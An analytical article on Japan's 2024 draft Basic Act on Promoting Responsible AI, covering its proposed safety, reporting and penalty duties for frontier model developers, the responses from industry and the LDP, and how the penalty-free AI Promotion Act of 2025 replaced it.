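# Japan's 2024 Draft "Basic Act on Promoting Responsible AI": Binding Duties for Frontier AI Developers

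## Who wrote the draft and why it argued for binding law

The Basic Act on Promoting Responsible AI (責任あるAI推進基本法, a provisional name) was a proposed Japanese law for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Five outside experts presented it on 16 February 2024 to a policy group of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's ruling party. The law would have required those developers, among other things, to test their models for safety and report regularly to the state. Until then, Japan had only asked AI companies to follow voluntary guidelines. The proposal never became a bill. Japan's first AI law, the AI Promotion Act of 2025, contains no penalties, and in November 2026 the government set out a plan to add binding duties to it.

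### An outline by volunteers

Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada and colleagues (2024) presented *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* ("Rough draft on legal governance for promoting responsible AI") as a set of 19 slides. The five wrote no articles or clauses and left much undecided, including the size of the fines.

Tonomura, Okada, Hayato Maruta and Masaharu Koyano are lawyers. The fifth author, Naoto Ikegai, is a law professor at Hitotsubashi University. They signed as volunteers (有志) from a working group attached to the LDP's Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs, a party body with no government powers. The project team's first AI white paper, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), lists Okada, Tonomura and Koyano as members of the working group, along with a McKinsey consultant and another lawyer. The team credited the group with much of the sorting of issues and drafting of the text.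 Ikegai had briefed the team on European and American information law on 31 January 2024, about two weeks before the presentation.

Accounts differ on whether this made the draft the party's position. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, attribute it to the LDP itself as a "concept note", and The Republic of Agora (2025) also calls it a concept paper from the ruling party. Sources closer to the event treat it as less official. Two weeks later, *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), from the research arm of the Tokyo law firm Atsumi & Sakai, described it as a "private proposal". The project team called it a 試案, or trial proposal, in the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), the April white paper in which it asked the government for a similar law. The less official description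 fits February 2024 better, because the slides were then only a submission to the project team. An LDP policy paper gains its standing from the party's Policy Research Council, which approved the 2023 white paper, according to a post by the project team's leader reproduced in nishio's *AI web3 White Paper*.

That leader was Masaaki Taira, a member of the House of Representatives, whom the 2023 white paper names as chair from the team's founding on 3 February 2023. Takuya Hirai, whom some accounts name as chair, headed the Digital Society Promotion Headquarters, the party organ to which the AI team and several others belonged. He signed the LDP's May 2024 digital policy report, *デジタル・ニッポン 2024* (2024), in that role.

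The authors were soon advising the government as well. By August 2024, Okada sat on the AI Strategy Council, the government's expert panel on AI, and Ikegai and Tonomura belonged to a new study group on AI regulation, according to the attendance list in the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第11回）・AI制度研究会（第1回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024).

### Japan's reliance on guidelines

Lawyers call guidelines of this kind soft law, which organisations follow voluntarily, as opposed to hard law, which the state can enforce. Japan settled on soft law for AI in 2019, when policymakers adopted the view that a non-binding framework would protect innovation. The LDP noted in 2023 that the government had not even been considering hard law for AI in general. Statutes on medicine, road traffic and other fields dealt with AI where it came up. Meanwhile, the government issued more guidelines. A timeline by CSIS (2025), the Center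 for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, lists the Cabinet Office's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI and the communications ministry's AI Utilization Guidelines, both from 2019, and the economy ministry's governance guidelines, which had reached version 1.1 by January 2022.

In January 2024 the two ministries published a draft that combined these texts into the AI Guidelines for Business. The draft applied to AI businesses generally and added requirements for advanced models, but it called only for voluntary efforts, as Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute pointed out. The final version followed in April.

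The requirements for advanced models came from the Hiroshima AI Process, which Prime Minister Fumio Kishida proposed at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. According to the Cabinet Office, the G7's digital ministers agreed that December on a package of principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, and the G7 leaders approved it. The code is not binding, and each country could back it with a statute or leave it to self-regulation. According to the LDP, Japan chose guidelines because they can change quickly as the technology does. Tonomura and colleagues wanted to reopen that choice for frontier models.

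The project team had raised doubts about soft law a year earlier. In its 2023 white paper, it noted that the leading models came mostly from Western platforms and that AI services crossed borders. It argued that rules far removed from other countries' could therefore isolate Japan's AI market, and that the risks of a wholly different framework would eventually outweigh the benefits. The team asked the government to study countermeasures, including legal regulation, against serious human rights violations, threats to national security and improper interference in democracy. It added that hard law alone could not cover such a fast-moving field.

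The white paper had sorted the problem by kinds of harm, whoever caused them. In the February 2024 draft, Tonomura and colleagues focused more narrowly on the developers of a small number of very capable models. Their reason was also different, as they worried most that the Japanese state might be unable to get the information it needed.

### The comparison with Europe, America and China

The case for legislating takes up only three slides. The first has a diagram that separates AI developers, providers and users and marks where existing statutes and the Hiroshima guidelines apply. Tonomura and colleagues use it to ask whether frontier models need their own legal regulation. The second slide compares Japan, which still relies mainly on guidelines, with the European Union, the United States and China, all of which they describe as moving from soft law to hard law. The third describes what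 could go wrong if Japan does not make the same move.

They were right about Europe. EU institutions had reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, with transparency and risk-reduction duties for foundation models (large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks) and heavier duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing them with fines. The slides give the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, but in the final Act that ceiling applies to prohibited uses of AI, and the provider of a general-purpose model faces at most €15 million or 3%.

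China also had binding rules, the interim measures on generative AI services in force since August 2023. The slides accurately describe them as banning discrimination in the design of algorithms and models, requiring a safety assessment for some services, and providing for government inspections and penalties. But they are a poor precedent for frontier regulation, because the safety assessment applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society, and a fairly weak model can do that if enough people use it.

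The American evidence is the weakest of the three. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI bound federal agencies, but the five authors concede on the slide that it set no rights, duties or penalties for private companies. They relied instead on a rule that the US Commerce Department had proposed on 29 January 2024, 18 days before their presentation. They described the rule as using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. They said it would make American cloud companies and their foreign resellers report on customers who train "dual-use" foundation models (powerful models with possible military or other dangerous uses) and would make violations a crime.

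They named the wrong statute. The proposed rule drew on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. That law does carry criminal penalties, so the point about crimes is still correct. But the rule would have required sellers of computing power to identify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. It did not regulate the developers of frontier models as such. Another part of the same executive order used the Defense Production Act, telling the Commerce Department to collect reports on training and safety tests from the developers themselves. That would have been a much closer precedent for the Japanese proposal than the rule on the slide, and the department proposed a standing rule for this reporting in September 2024.

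Neither rule was final when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Even before that, the claim that America was turning to binding law was overstated. In April 2024 the LDP itself described the American approach as voluntary commitments by the big developers, with existing laws applied mainly for national security.

The "only Japan" claim also depended on which countries were compared, because the slide leaves out Britain and Canada. In their survey of the G7, Habuka and Socol de la Osa list Canada's AI act as a proposal and group Britain with Japan and the United States, as countries leaning towards rules for particular industries or for powerful models. In February 2024 no G7 country outside the EU had a statute on frontier models. Still, Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who finished their survey that autumn, found an international trend towards binding legislation, so the five saw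 the trend much as specialists did.

This trend did not last. The Republic of Agora reported that by the end of 2024 the prospects for tough regulation in both the United States and Europe had changed significantly. In *透明性を起点としたAIの適正性確保に向けた提言*, a University of Tokyo policy paper on AI transparency, Kudo, Jitsuzumi and Ema (2026) judged that the major countries were too far apart for consistent regulation in the short term. In August 2026, One Asia Lawyers' *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026) still described Japan's AI rules as a statute without penalties, with soft law covering the rest.

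An argument that Japan should legislate because other countries were doing so would have lost most of its force by 2025. The authors had a second argument, about information, that does not depend on what other countries do.

### What Tokyo might not be able to find out

The slide on risks sketches two situations.

In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima process and similar frameworks builds a frontier model, and services based on it spread in Japan. The Japanese government knows nothing about the model's specifications, its training data, or how the company handles security and information, so it cannot assess the risk. Tonomura and colleagues think this could be a serious economic security problem.

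The other is about American and European models. In normal times, their developers can be expected to give the Japanese government some information voluntarily, in line with the Hiroshima code. But if something goes wrong, a developer will first give the details to the Western authorities that have legal powers over it, while Japan will learn less, and later. The authors fear that the damage could spread in the meantime.

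Both situations are hypothetical, and the slide cites no incident of either kind. They share a heading about Japan being the only country without legal regulation, but they depend on different things. The fear of waiting in line during an emergency makes sense only if other governments have stronger claims on the developer. The EU has such a claim because its AI Act obliges providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. In the United States, the federal order is no longer in force, but California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency. Japan could therefore still have to wait, though the queue is not quite the one envisaged in February 2024. It is less certain that a Japanese statute would move Tokyo up the queue. A legal deadline gives a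 company a reason not to leave a regulator until last, but a developer in San Francisco may still deal first with the authorities that can do it the most harm.

The worry about an unknown model would be just as real if no other country regulated AI, so it is probably the stronger of the two arguments. But a company that ignores voluntary codes may ignore a Japanese statute too, particularly if it has no office or assets in Japan to inspect or fine. The drafters knew that the law's reach was a problem and listed its geographical scope among the questions still to settle. Models with freely downloadable weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) are even harder to regulate, because a Japanese firm can run one without the developer selling anything in Japan. The government could at least test such a model itself, but the tests would not show what data went into it or how well the developer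 guards its systems.

Kudo and colleagues favour incentives over statutes for now as a way to get information from companies. They want more firms to publish transparency reports voluntarily, and they point to institutional investors, whose shareholder proposals on AI transparency have increased since 2023. This could well improve what the Japanese government knows about the large Western developers in ordinary times, but it would help little in the two situations on the slide. Officials will not learn from a report published months earlier what is happening during an incident, and a company that has stayed outside the Hiroshima process may have no such investors to satisfy.

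## Which developers the draft covered and what it required of them

Tonomura and colleagues divided the proposed law into five parts. Under the first, the state would promote AI by subsidising research, training specialists and strengthening the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government had set up that same month. The other four parts dealt with frontier models. The state would designate certain developers, require them to make seven safety arrangements, supervise them through regular reports, and punish violations.

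### Designation

The government would name the developers of foundation models "of a certain scale and purpose" as designated developers (特定AI基盤モデル開発者), and the duties would apply only to them. A company that built a service on somebody else's model would have no duties. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute understood the draft as not meant to cover small models or startups, but the slides contain no exemption for startups, and a startup that trains a very large model would fit their description.

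The draft left open most of the criteria for deciding which developers it would cover. It even left open whether regulating foundation model developers in particular was necessary and acceptable, although the whole scheme depends on both being true.

The draft suggested judging a model's scale and purpose by its number of parameters (the model's weights), its training data, and whether it is for general use. It did not mention the computing power used in training, although both the American and the European rules relied on it. Biden's executive order asked for reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25. A developer can estimate that figure before training starts, but any fixed threshold would need regular revision because small new models keep catching up with large old ones.

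The government would also have to identify these developers. It could require companies to notify it, and the drafters asked whether to punish those that failed to. Or it could designate companies on its own initiative, and the drafters asked whether it would need powers to investigate them before designating them.

The draft was modelled on an existing Japanese law for online platforms. Under Article 4 of the *Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Specified Digital Platforms* (2020, Japanese Law Translation), a platform above a certain size must notify the economy ministry, and the minister then designates it. Size is measured by sales, user numbers and similar figures, which outsiders can roughly estimate. Outsiders cannot see how many parameters a closed model has or what data its developer trained it on, so an AI company that failed to notify would be harder to catch.

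The draft also raised the possibility of limiting the law's reach to models "used" in services provided in Japan (the quotation marks are in the original). On a broad reading, the law would cover a foreign developer if a Japanese shop's chatbot called its model over the internet. On a narrow reading, it would cover the developer only if the developer itself offered a service in Japan.

### The seven duties

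The draft calls the seven requirements 体制整備義務 (organisational duties), which means duties to have a system in place. A developer that tested its model properly but still missed a danger would therefore probably not have broken the law.

The draft's list of duties comes from promises that seven American companies made in July 2023, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reports that eight more companies signed that September, bringing the total to the 15 that the draft counts. The drafters described the duties as matching the American list in principle, but they shortened the wording, and some of the changes could matter.

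| White House commitment | Duty in the draft | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models, in-house and with outsiders, for misuse, societal risks and threats to national security | Test AI "in particularly high-risk areas" for safety, in-house and with outsiders | "Areas" may now limit which AI needs testing |
| 2. Work toward sharing information on risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | Share risk information among companies and government | Firmer, but less specific |
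| 3. Invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders to keep unreleased model weights safe | Invest in cybersecurity that protects unreleased weights | No mention of insiders |
| 4. Encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses | Detection and reporting of vulnerabilities by third parties | Only one of the slides keeps the idea of encouragement |
| 5. Let users tell whether audio or images are AI-generated, for example with watermarks | Adopt a way of telling users that generative AI is in use | No longer limited to audio and images |
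| 6. Publish capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and societal risks | Publish AI's capabilities, limits "etc." | Uses and societal risks disappear into the "etc." |
| 7. Prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and privacy | Promote research on AI's societal risks | Little |
| 8. Develop frontier AI to help with society's greatest challenges | None | Dropped |

The new wording on testing could have the largest effect. In the American text, "areas" such as biology and cybersecurity are the dangers a company looks for in its model. In the draft, "areas" describes the AI itself, and a general-purpose model does not obviously belong to any area. BSA (2024), a software trade association, took the word to mean fields such as medicine and asked the LDP to narrow the duty further, to high-risk uses. On that reading, a developer might never have to check whether its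 general-purpose model helps people build biological weapons, although these came first in the White House's list of things to test for.

The fourth duty was also easy to misread. For this item, the American companies had promised bug bounties, which reward outsiders who report flaws. Tonomura and colleagues labelled this row of their comparison "third-party verification". BSA read the duty as a hint at compulsory outside audits and asked them to remove it.

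The draft gave no reason for dropping the eighth commitment and only put a dash beside it. Most likely the commitment was not considered a safety measure. The draft made solving social problems an aim of its first part, on government support for AI, and a duty to help with problems such as climate change would be hard to enforce with fines.

The draft's scope also differs from that of the American promises of July 2023. The American promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then released. The Japanese duties would fall on the developer, and the slides leave open whether those duties would also cover its older and weaker models.

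### What a legal duty would have changed

The American companies meant their promises to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House described them as a first step towards binding obligations. How well the companies kept them in the meantime is hard to establish. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence from 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. By the end of 2024, the average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible with 11 zeros and no score above two thirds.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned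 the point for sharing information with the government.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Except in the sixth commitment, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and a careful developer has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. A regulator with a right to regular reports could see such details in confidence. This confidential reporting is probably the most useful thing a statute would have added. The statute would also have applied to developers that had never signed anything, and no developer could have withdrawn from it.

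Somebody would have to decide what counts as compliance. In the study by Wang and colleagues, two researchers separately scored companies on each of 480 judgements and disagreed about a quarter of the time, which the study attributes largely to ambiguous wording. "Promote research on societal risks" would be just as ambiguous in a Japanese statute, where a single research grant might satisfy it. Vagueness is a bigger problem in a statute than in a company's promise, because a state has to show what a duty required before it can fine anyone for breaching it. The draft left private bodies to fill in the details.

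### Co-regulation

The drafters called their approach co-regulation (共同規制). The law would state the seven duties in general terms, and each company or its industry association would write and publish standards or codes of conduct to make them concrete. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute says these could cover, for example, the level of cybersecurity and the scale and frequency of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful.

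One model was the EU's system of harmonised standards. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the technical detail. If the European Commission accepts a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The slide equates these standards with the CE mark, but the CE mark is the label a manufacturer puts on a product that meets the rules. The system gives companies certainty, but it can be slow, and the standards bodies missed their original April 2025 deadline for the AI Act.

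Another was the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Under it, the European Commission invites platforms and other interested parties to draw up codes of conduct together, so the companies have to negotiate with their critics. The draft asked whether Japan needed something similar. The EU later used roughly this approach for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted a code of practice in consultation with companies and civil society, and it was published in July 2025.

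The draft devotes a whole slide to Japan's platform law, which covers large online shopping malls, app stores and digital advertising. According to the economy ministry's outline, *Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Specified Digital Platforms* (2025), designated platforms must disclose their terms, set up their own procedures for dealing fairly with the businesses that sell through them, and submit a yearly report with a self-assessment. The ministry consults business users, consumers and academics and publishes its evaluation. If a platform does not disclose its terms properly, the ministry can publicly recommend a remedy and then order it, and disobeying the order is punishable. In August 2024 the ministry issued recommendations to Amazon and Apple.

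The draft follows the same cycle of reports and published reviews as the platform law. Under Article 7 of the platform law, the minister writes the guidelines for a platform's internal procedures, whereas the draft would have left this to the companies and their associations. Article 8 of the platform law lets the minister only recommend improvements to those procedures. The law's orders and penalties enforce its disclosure rules, which Article 5 sets out in detail. Most of the draft's seven duties concern internal arrangements, so it would have attached penalties where the platform law has none.

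Even the platform law has critics on both sides. Some call it "toothless", according to MLex's *Japan's digital-transparency law to remain key for fair platform practices*. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained in JANE (2025) that the ministry's evaluations "request" and "expect" things of platforms without explaining what these words mean. It warned the ministry against using them to add duties with no legal basis.

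There is a good case for flexibility, because methods for testing frontier models change within months, and in 2024 the leading companies knew far more about them than any Japanese ministry did. But there are few frontier developers, so an industry association would consist of the companies that the law was meant to control. The draft would also let a single company write its own standard. A company could then protect itself by writing a weak one, since a court would hesitate to punish it for doing what its published standard required.

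Wang and colleagues' study offers some indirect evidence on industry bodies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers that publishes safety guidance, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. But the members are also among the richest and most closely watched developers, so the guidance may explain little of the difference.

The draft raised the question of whether to involve outside interests in writing the codes and whether private bodies should certify companies. But it gave nobody the power to approve or reject a standard, which is the most serious gap in the scheme. It could easily have let a minister refuse a weak standard, much as the European Commission can.

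### Reports, inspections and penalties

A designated developer would have to report regularly to the state, or to a third party such as AISI, on how it was meeting the seven duties. The draft did not specify how often, or whether the developer would also have to make the information public. The state would review the reports and publish its findings, and it could consult interested parties during the review. In some cases it could ask the developer to correct problems. If a developer was not meeting its duties, or if an incident occurred, officials could demand further reports and inspect its premises.

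This arrangement is surprisingly weak for emergencies, since one reason for proposing the law was that the government might learn of an incident too late. The regular reports would describe a developer's safety arrangements, and the slides set no deadline for reporting an incident. Officials could ask questions after an incident, but only if they had heard about it. The duty to share risk information might require a developer to tell them, depending on how the industry's own standard defined that duty.

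The penalties would be administrative fines (課徴金), which an agency can impose itself, and criminal penalties, which need a prosecution. Two slides differ on what would trigger them. The detailed slide lists breaches of the reporting duty and of orders, while the summary slide lists breaches of "duties and orders", which would include the seven organisational duties. If a developer skipped outside testing and admitted this in its report, the state could fine it at once under the summary slide's version, but under the detailed version it would face no penalty unless it then defied an order.

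The drafters probably meant the narrower version. It is closer to the platform law, and it would be hard to prosecute someone for breaching a duty when private bodies had not yet written what it required. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute also summarised the penalties in the narrower form. But when the LDP asked the government for a law in its April 2024 white paper, it reprinted only the summary slide, which has the wider wording.

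The draft did not specify the size of the fines, which violations would be crimes, or when the law would take effect. It proposed no ban on any model, and none of the powers on the slides clearly allowed the state to stop a release or take a model off the market. It also did not specify when a request to fix a problem would become an order.

### A foreign developer, step by step

Halden AI is a hypothetical company based in a country outside the Hiroshima process, with no office in Japan. It has trained a large general-purpose model, which a Japanese insurer uses over the internet to answer customers' questions.

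Halden looks like the kind of developer the draft was aimed at, but without a threshold nobody can be sure. If the law covers every model in use in Japan, the insurer's contract is enough to bring Halden under it. Halden may not know this, or may choose not to notify anyone. The insurer has no duty to tell the government whose model it uses, so officials might first learn of Halden from news reports.

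If officials find out about a developer and designate it, they must then deliver the notice. The platform law also applies to foreign companies. In April 2021 the ministry designated Amazon, Apple and Google under it, along with Rakuten and Yahoo, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Designation of Amazon, Rakuten, Yahoo, Apple and Google*. METI's Japanese outline says that law allows service by public notice, so a company cannot avoid a document by being hard to reach. The law's guidelines also deal with appointing a manager in Japan. The draft mentions neither service by public notice nor the appointment of a manager in Japan.

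Halden then has to meet the seven duties. It belongs to no industry association, so it publishes its own standard, under which two employees and an outside consultant test each new model for a day. Nobody has the power to reject the standard. Halden sends its first report to AISI, and the state publishes a critical review and asks for more thorough testing. Officials still do not know what data Halden used to train the model, because none of the seven duties clearly requires Halden to tell them.

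A few months later, the model begins revealing customers' medical details to strangers. The insurer notices before the government does. Officials demand a report from Halden and want to inspect its offices, but they cannot inspect offices in another country without that government's consent. Halden does not reply, which is a violation under either version of the penalties if they cover these special reports as well as the regular ones. The state can impose a fine of whatever size the finished law allows, but it would have trouble collecting the money.

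The same powers would be much more effective against a large American developer with offices and customers in Japan. With Halden, the government's best hope is that the insurer will not want to keep a supplier that the state has publicly criticised, but the draft would not require the insurer to stop using the model.

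## How industry and government responded, and the 2025 law without penalties

News of the draft came out on 15 February 2024, a day before the five experts presented it, when the business newspaper Nikkei reported that the LDP would ask the government for a law on generative AI within the year. Sugiyama and Komiya, in *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, relayed the story for Reuters and named OpenAI as an example of the developers that would face penalties. They gave disinformation and violations of rights as the reasons for the law, whereas Tonomura and colleagues had based much of their case on what the state might be unable to find out.

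Lawyers took the draft calmly. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute pointed out that, unlike the European rules, the draft would not immediately ban or restrict particular models or services because of their content. The institute saw it as part of "agile governance", the practice of continually revising rules as technology and society change.

### What companies said about the draft

AI companies had access to the project team at the time. According to the LDP's list of the team's meetings, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business spoke to the team on 8 February, eight days before the presentation, and the AI Governance Association did so on 21 February, five days after it. The list gives only the topics, which were new products for the companies and "AI governance" for the association, so it doesn't show what any of them thought of the draft.

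The software association BSA documented its position much more fully. Its members include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and IBM, but not OpenAI, Google or Meta. In comments of 11 April 2024, it supported the draft's aims but objected to most of its methods.

BSA wanted the law to focus on how people use AI. It proposed duties for AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment. Developers would share these duties with the companies that use their systems, whereas the draft covered only developers. BSA was also wary of any legal definition of a frontier model, because the technology was changing quickly.

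BSA also opposed compulsory testing by outsiders, arguing that a separate team of employees could find the same risks without exposing trade secrets or security details. Outside auditors had few agreed standards to apply in 2024, so BSA had a fair point that one company's audit results might not be comparable with another's.

BSA's objection to the reporting duty was more fundamental. It feared that broad reports would overwhelm regulators with paperwork, and it asked that developers be free to withhold anything that might contain trade secrets. This would have defeated much of the draft's purpose, because a company's training data and security measures for its models are among its most closely guarded secrets, and they are also what the drafters feared the government would never learn. BSA also made a more modest request that officials keep the reports confidential, which would have solved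 most of the trade secret problem.

### What the party asked for

BSA's comments bear the same date as the LDP's white paper, so they probably came too late to influence it. In the white paper, the project team kept voluntary guidelines as the basis of Japan's policy. It also asked the government for a "minimum necessary" legal framework for AI models with extremely high risks, drawing on the draft's ideas. The team argued that as AI took on important roles in society, it could not remain a black box in some situations.

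The team endorsed binding duties but left the government to decide which models to cover and what duties to impose, in light of developments abroad. It set no deadline for this, although it wanted measures against false information by that summer. The white paper mentions penalties only in its attached summary of the draft. It also called for Japan to become the world's most "AI-friendly" country, a slogan that outlasted the request for binding duties.

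For a few weeks, the government also seemed to be moving toward binding rules. On 1 May, in *Japan Mulls Regulations for AI Development, Nikkei Says*, Allan (2024) relayed another Nikkei report that the government was considering rules for large AI developers, both Japanese and foreign, and aimed to submit a bill in 2025. The rules could include reports on risks and fines for noncompliance.

### The government's paper of May 2024

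Later that month, the AI Strategy Team, a group of government officials, wrote a paper on regulation for the AI Strategy Council. The team asked whether Japan needed a law to regulate large foundation models but did not answer the question. *Japan Shifting AI Strategy* (Habuka, 2025) therefore overstates the paper's position by counting it, with the February draft, as a recommendation to regulate these models. The officials had been studying how to get companies to follow the guidelines since November 2023, before the draft appeared.

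They sorted AI businesses by role and by the risk of their systems. The main candidates for a new law were developers of high-risk AI with a large impact, such as big foundation models. Existing laws in areas such as medicine and transport would cover most high-risk uses, and the guidelines would be enough for everyone else, including startups and researchers.

The officials also improved on the draft in two places. They suggested that government and industry write the detailed standards together in a specialist body such as AISI, instead of leaving this to the companies. They also raised the possibility of dealing with developers that ignored the law by acting where others supply or use those developers' AI. Such a rule might have let the state tell the Japanese insurer to stop using Halden's model.

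They set out arguments on both sides. Regulation might make people more confident about using AI, but it would cost companies money, might discourage them from trying new things, and would be hard to enforce online against firms that refused to comply. They also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. AI models are opaque, so officials would depend on private expertise to enforce any rules. The team wanted to gather experts in AISI whether or not Japan regulated AI.

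### The study group's answer

The AI study group first met on 2 August 2024. Its chair was Yutaka Matsuo, a professor at the University of Tokyo who also chaired the AI Strategy Council. Besides Ikegai and Tonomura, the 14 members included people from Fujitsu, NTT and NEC, and the NEC member also represented Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. The group held three hearings in August and September. Google, Microsoft's Japanese arm and Meta appeared at the last one, on 12 September. The group did not meet again until 26 December, when it discussed a draft of its report. At a half-hour joint meeting that morning, the group and the Council approved the draft, and Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba asked for a bill.

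In the final interim report of February 2025, the study group and the Council concluded that the law should regulate only problems that the state cannot expect companies to deal with voluntarily. They doubted that size was a good test of which models to regulate, since some smaller models now performed very well, but did not decide what to use instead.

The concern about information remained, and the group wanted a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies for information and for investigating serious incidents. It did not propose penalties for companies that refused. It reasoned that even a law without penalties has some effect on companies if it spells out their responsibilities.

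Ikegai, Tonomura and Okada, who worked on the draft, all attended the 26 December meeting, but it is hard to tell what they thought of the plan. The official minutes of the Council and study group's joint meeting, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), do not identify which member made each remark. They do record that nobody objected when Matsuo asked for approval. One unnamed member called the plan the best available for now, because it left most risks to existing laws and filled the gaps with a new one. Matsuo thought the group had moved beyond a simple choice between hard and soft law.

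The three also attended the meeting on 4 February 2025, when the members approved the final version, again without objection. According to the minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), one member argued that the state's duty to protect lives and property can outweigh short-term innovation. Taira, who had led the project team when it received the draft, attended as digital minister and promised to keep working to make Japan the world's most AI-friendly country.

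### Why the government pulled back

The best-documented reason is confidence in existing laws. The interim report lists 14 risks, from leaked secrets to deepfakes, and Japanese laws that apply to 13 of them. The entry is "none" for the other risk, which is humans losing control of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people). Most of these laws deal with harm to particular people or with misuse, such as fraud or writing a computer virus. They do little to help officials learn how a developer trained a model or how well the developer guards it, so their existence does not rebut the main argument for the draft.

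Fear of falling behind is also well documented. The Cabinet Office's summary of the 2025 bill ranks Japan twelfth in the world in private AI investment in 2023, with about $0.7 billion against $67.2 billion in the United States. Only 9% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% of Americans. The study group added that Japanese companies are so careful to obey the law that new rules might make them hesitate more than necessary.

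That is a good argument against regulating everyone who uses AI, but it is weaker against the draft, which would have put duties on a few developers, mostly American, and none on the Japanese companies using their models. It would be stronger if the duties led foreign developers to keep their models out of Japan. The group came close to making this point when it noted that compatible rules help people in Japan use AI services from around the world. But the draft's duties came from promises the American companies had already made in the United States. Public opinion also favored regulation. In a survey the Cabinet Office cites in the same summary, 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, and only 13% thought existing rules made it safe to use.

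Habuka's other explanations include Donald Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order. The dates do not fit well, because the repeal came more than three weeks after the study group approved its draft. The group then updated the text, but its secretariat told members that the revisions did not change the substance. Trump's election in November may still have mattered, since he had promised the repeal.

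Habuka also points to the October 2024 general election, in which the LDP lost its majority, making ambitious bills harder to pass. This is plausible, and both elections took place during the study group's long break between meetings, but it is an inference that the interim report does not give as a reason. The documents better support another of his explanations, that methods for assessing the safety of advanced models were still limited. The study group noted that work on international standards was still under way, and BSA had made a similar point about audits.

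The evidence on the effect of business resistance is mixed. BSA had asked the LDP to fill only the gaps in existing law and to avoid singling out particular technologies, and the study group adopted both principles. It did not adopt BSA's alternative, which was to create new duties for high-risk uses, and mostly left those uses to existing laws. Companies had many chances to argue their case, but none of these documents shows that they changed the group's position.

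Their later comments concern the interim report, by which time the binding duties had been dropped. The Japan Association of New Economy's *「AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会 中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見書* (2025) supported the report's emphasis on promoting innovation. The public consultation drew 4,557 comments, about 340 of them from 38 companies and other organisations. Many organisations asked the government not to go too far with investigations and certification.

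### The AI Promotion Act

In January 2025, before the bill reached parliament, something close to a situation the drafters had imagined happened. DeepSeek, a company from China, which is outside the Hiroshima process, released a powerful, cheap model that quickly became popular in Japan. Habuka reports that many Japanese technology companies began offering their own versions. On 6 February, the government warned ministries that DeepSeek stored data in China, where it was subject to Chinese law, but it did not restrict private use. Ishiba told parliament that the coming law would let the government start with guidance and take stronger measures if that failed.

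Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Under Article 16, the state collects information on AI, analyses cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice. Under Article 7, businesses "must cooperate" with government measures. Article 25 lets the new AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet, ask anyone for help when it particularly needs it. The Act does not spell out any measures stronger than guidance and advice, and it has no fines, criminal penalties, compulsory reports or inspections.

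None of the draft's seven duties became a duty on developers.

| Draft | Closest provision in the Act |
|---|---|
| Test high-risk AI, in-house and with outsiders | None; state guidelines (Article 13) can recommend it |
| Share risk information with other companies and government | Cooperate with the state (Articles 7 and 25); nothing on sharing between companies |
| Protect unreleased model weights | None specific to weights |
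| Have third parties find and report weaknesses | None |
| Tell users when generative AI is in use | Transparency as a general principle (Article 3) |
| Publish capabilities and limits | The same general principle |
| Promote research on societal risks | The state studies harmful cases itself (Article 16) |
| Report regularly and accept inspections | The state collects information but cannot compel it (Article 16) |
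| Fines and criminal penalties | Guidance and advice (Article 16) |

The Act kept only the part of the draft about promoting AI. It commits the state to supporting research, sharing computing facilities and data, and training specialists. It also moves much of the work of finding risks from the developer to the government.

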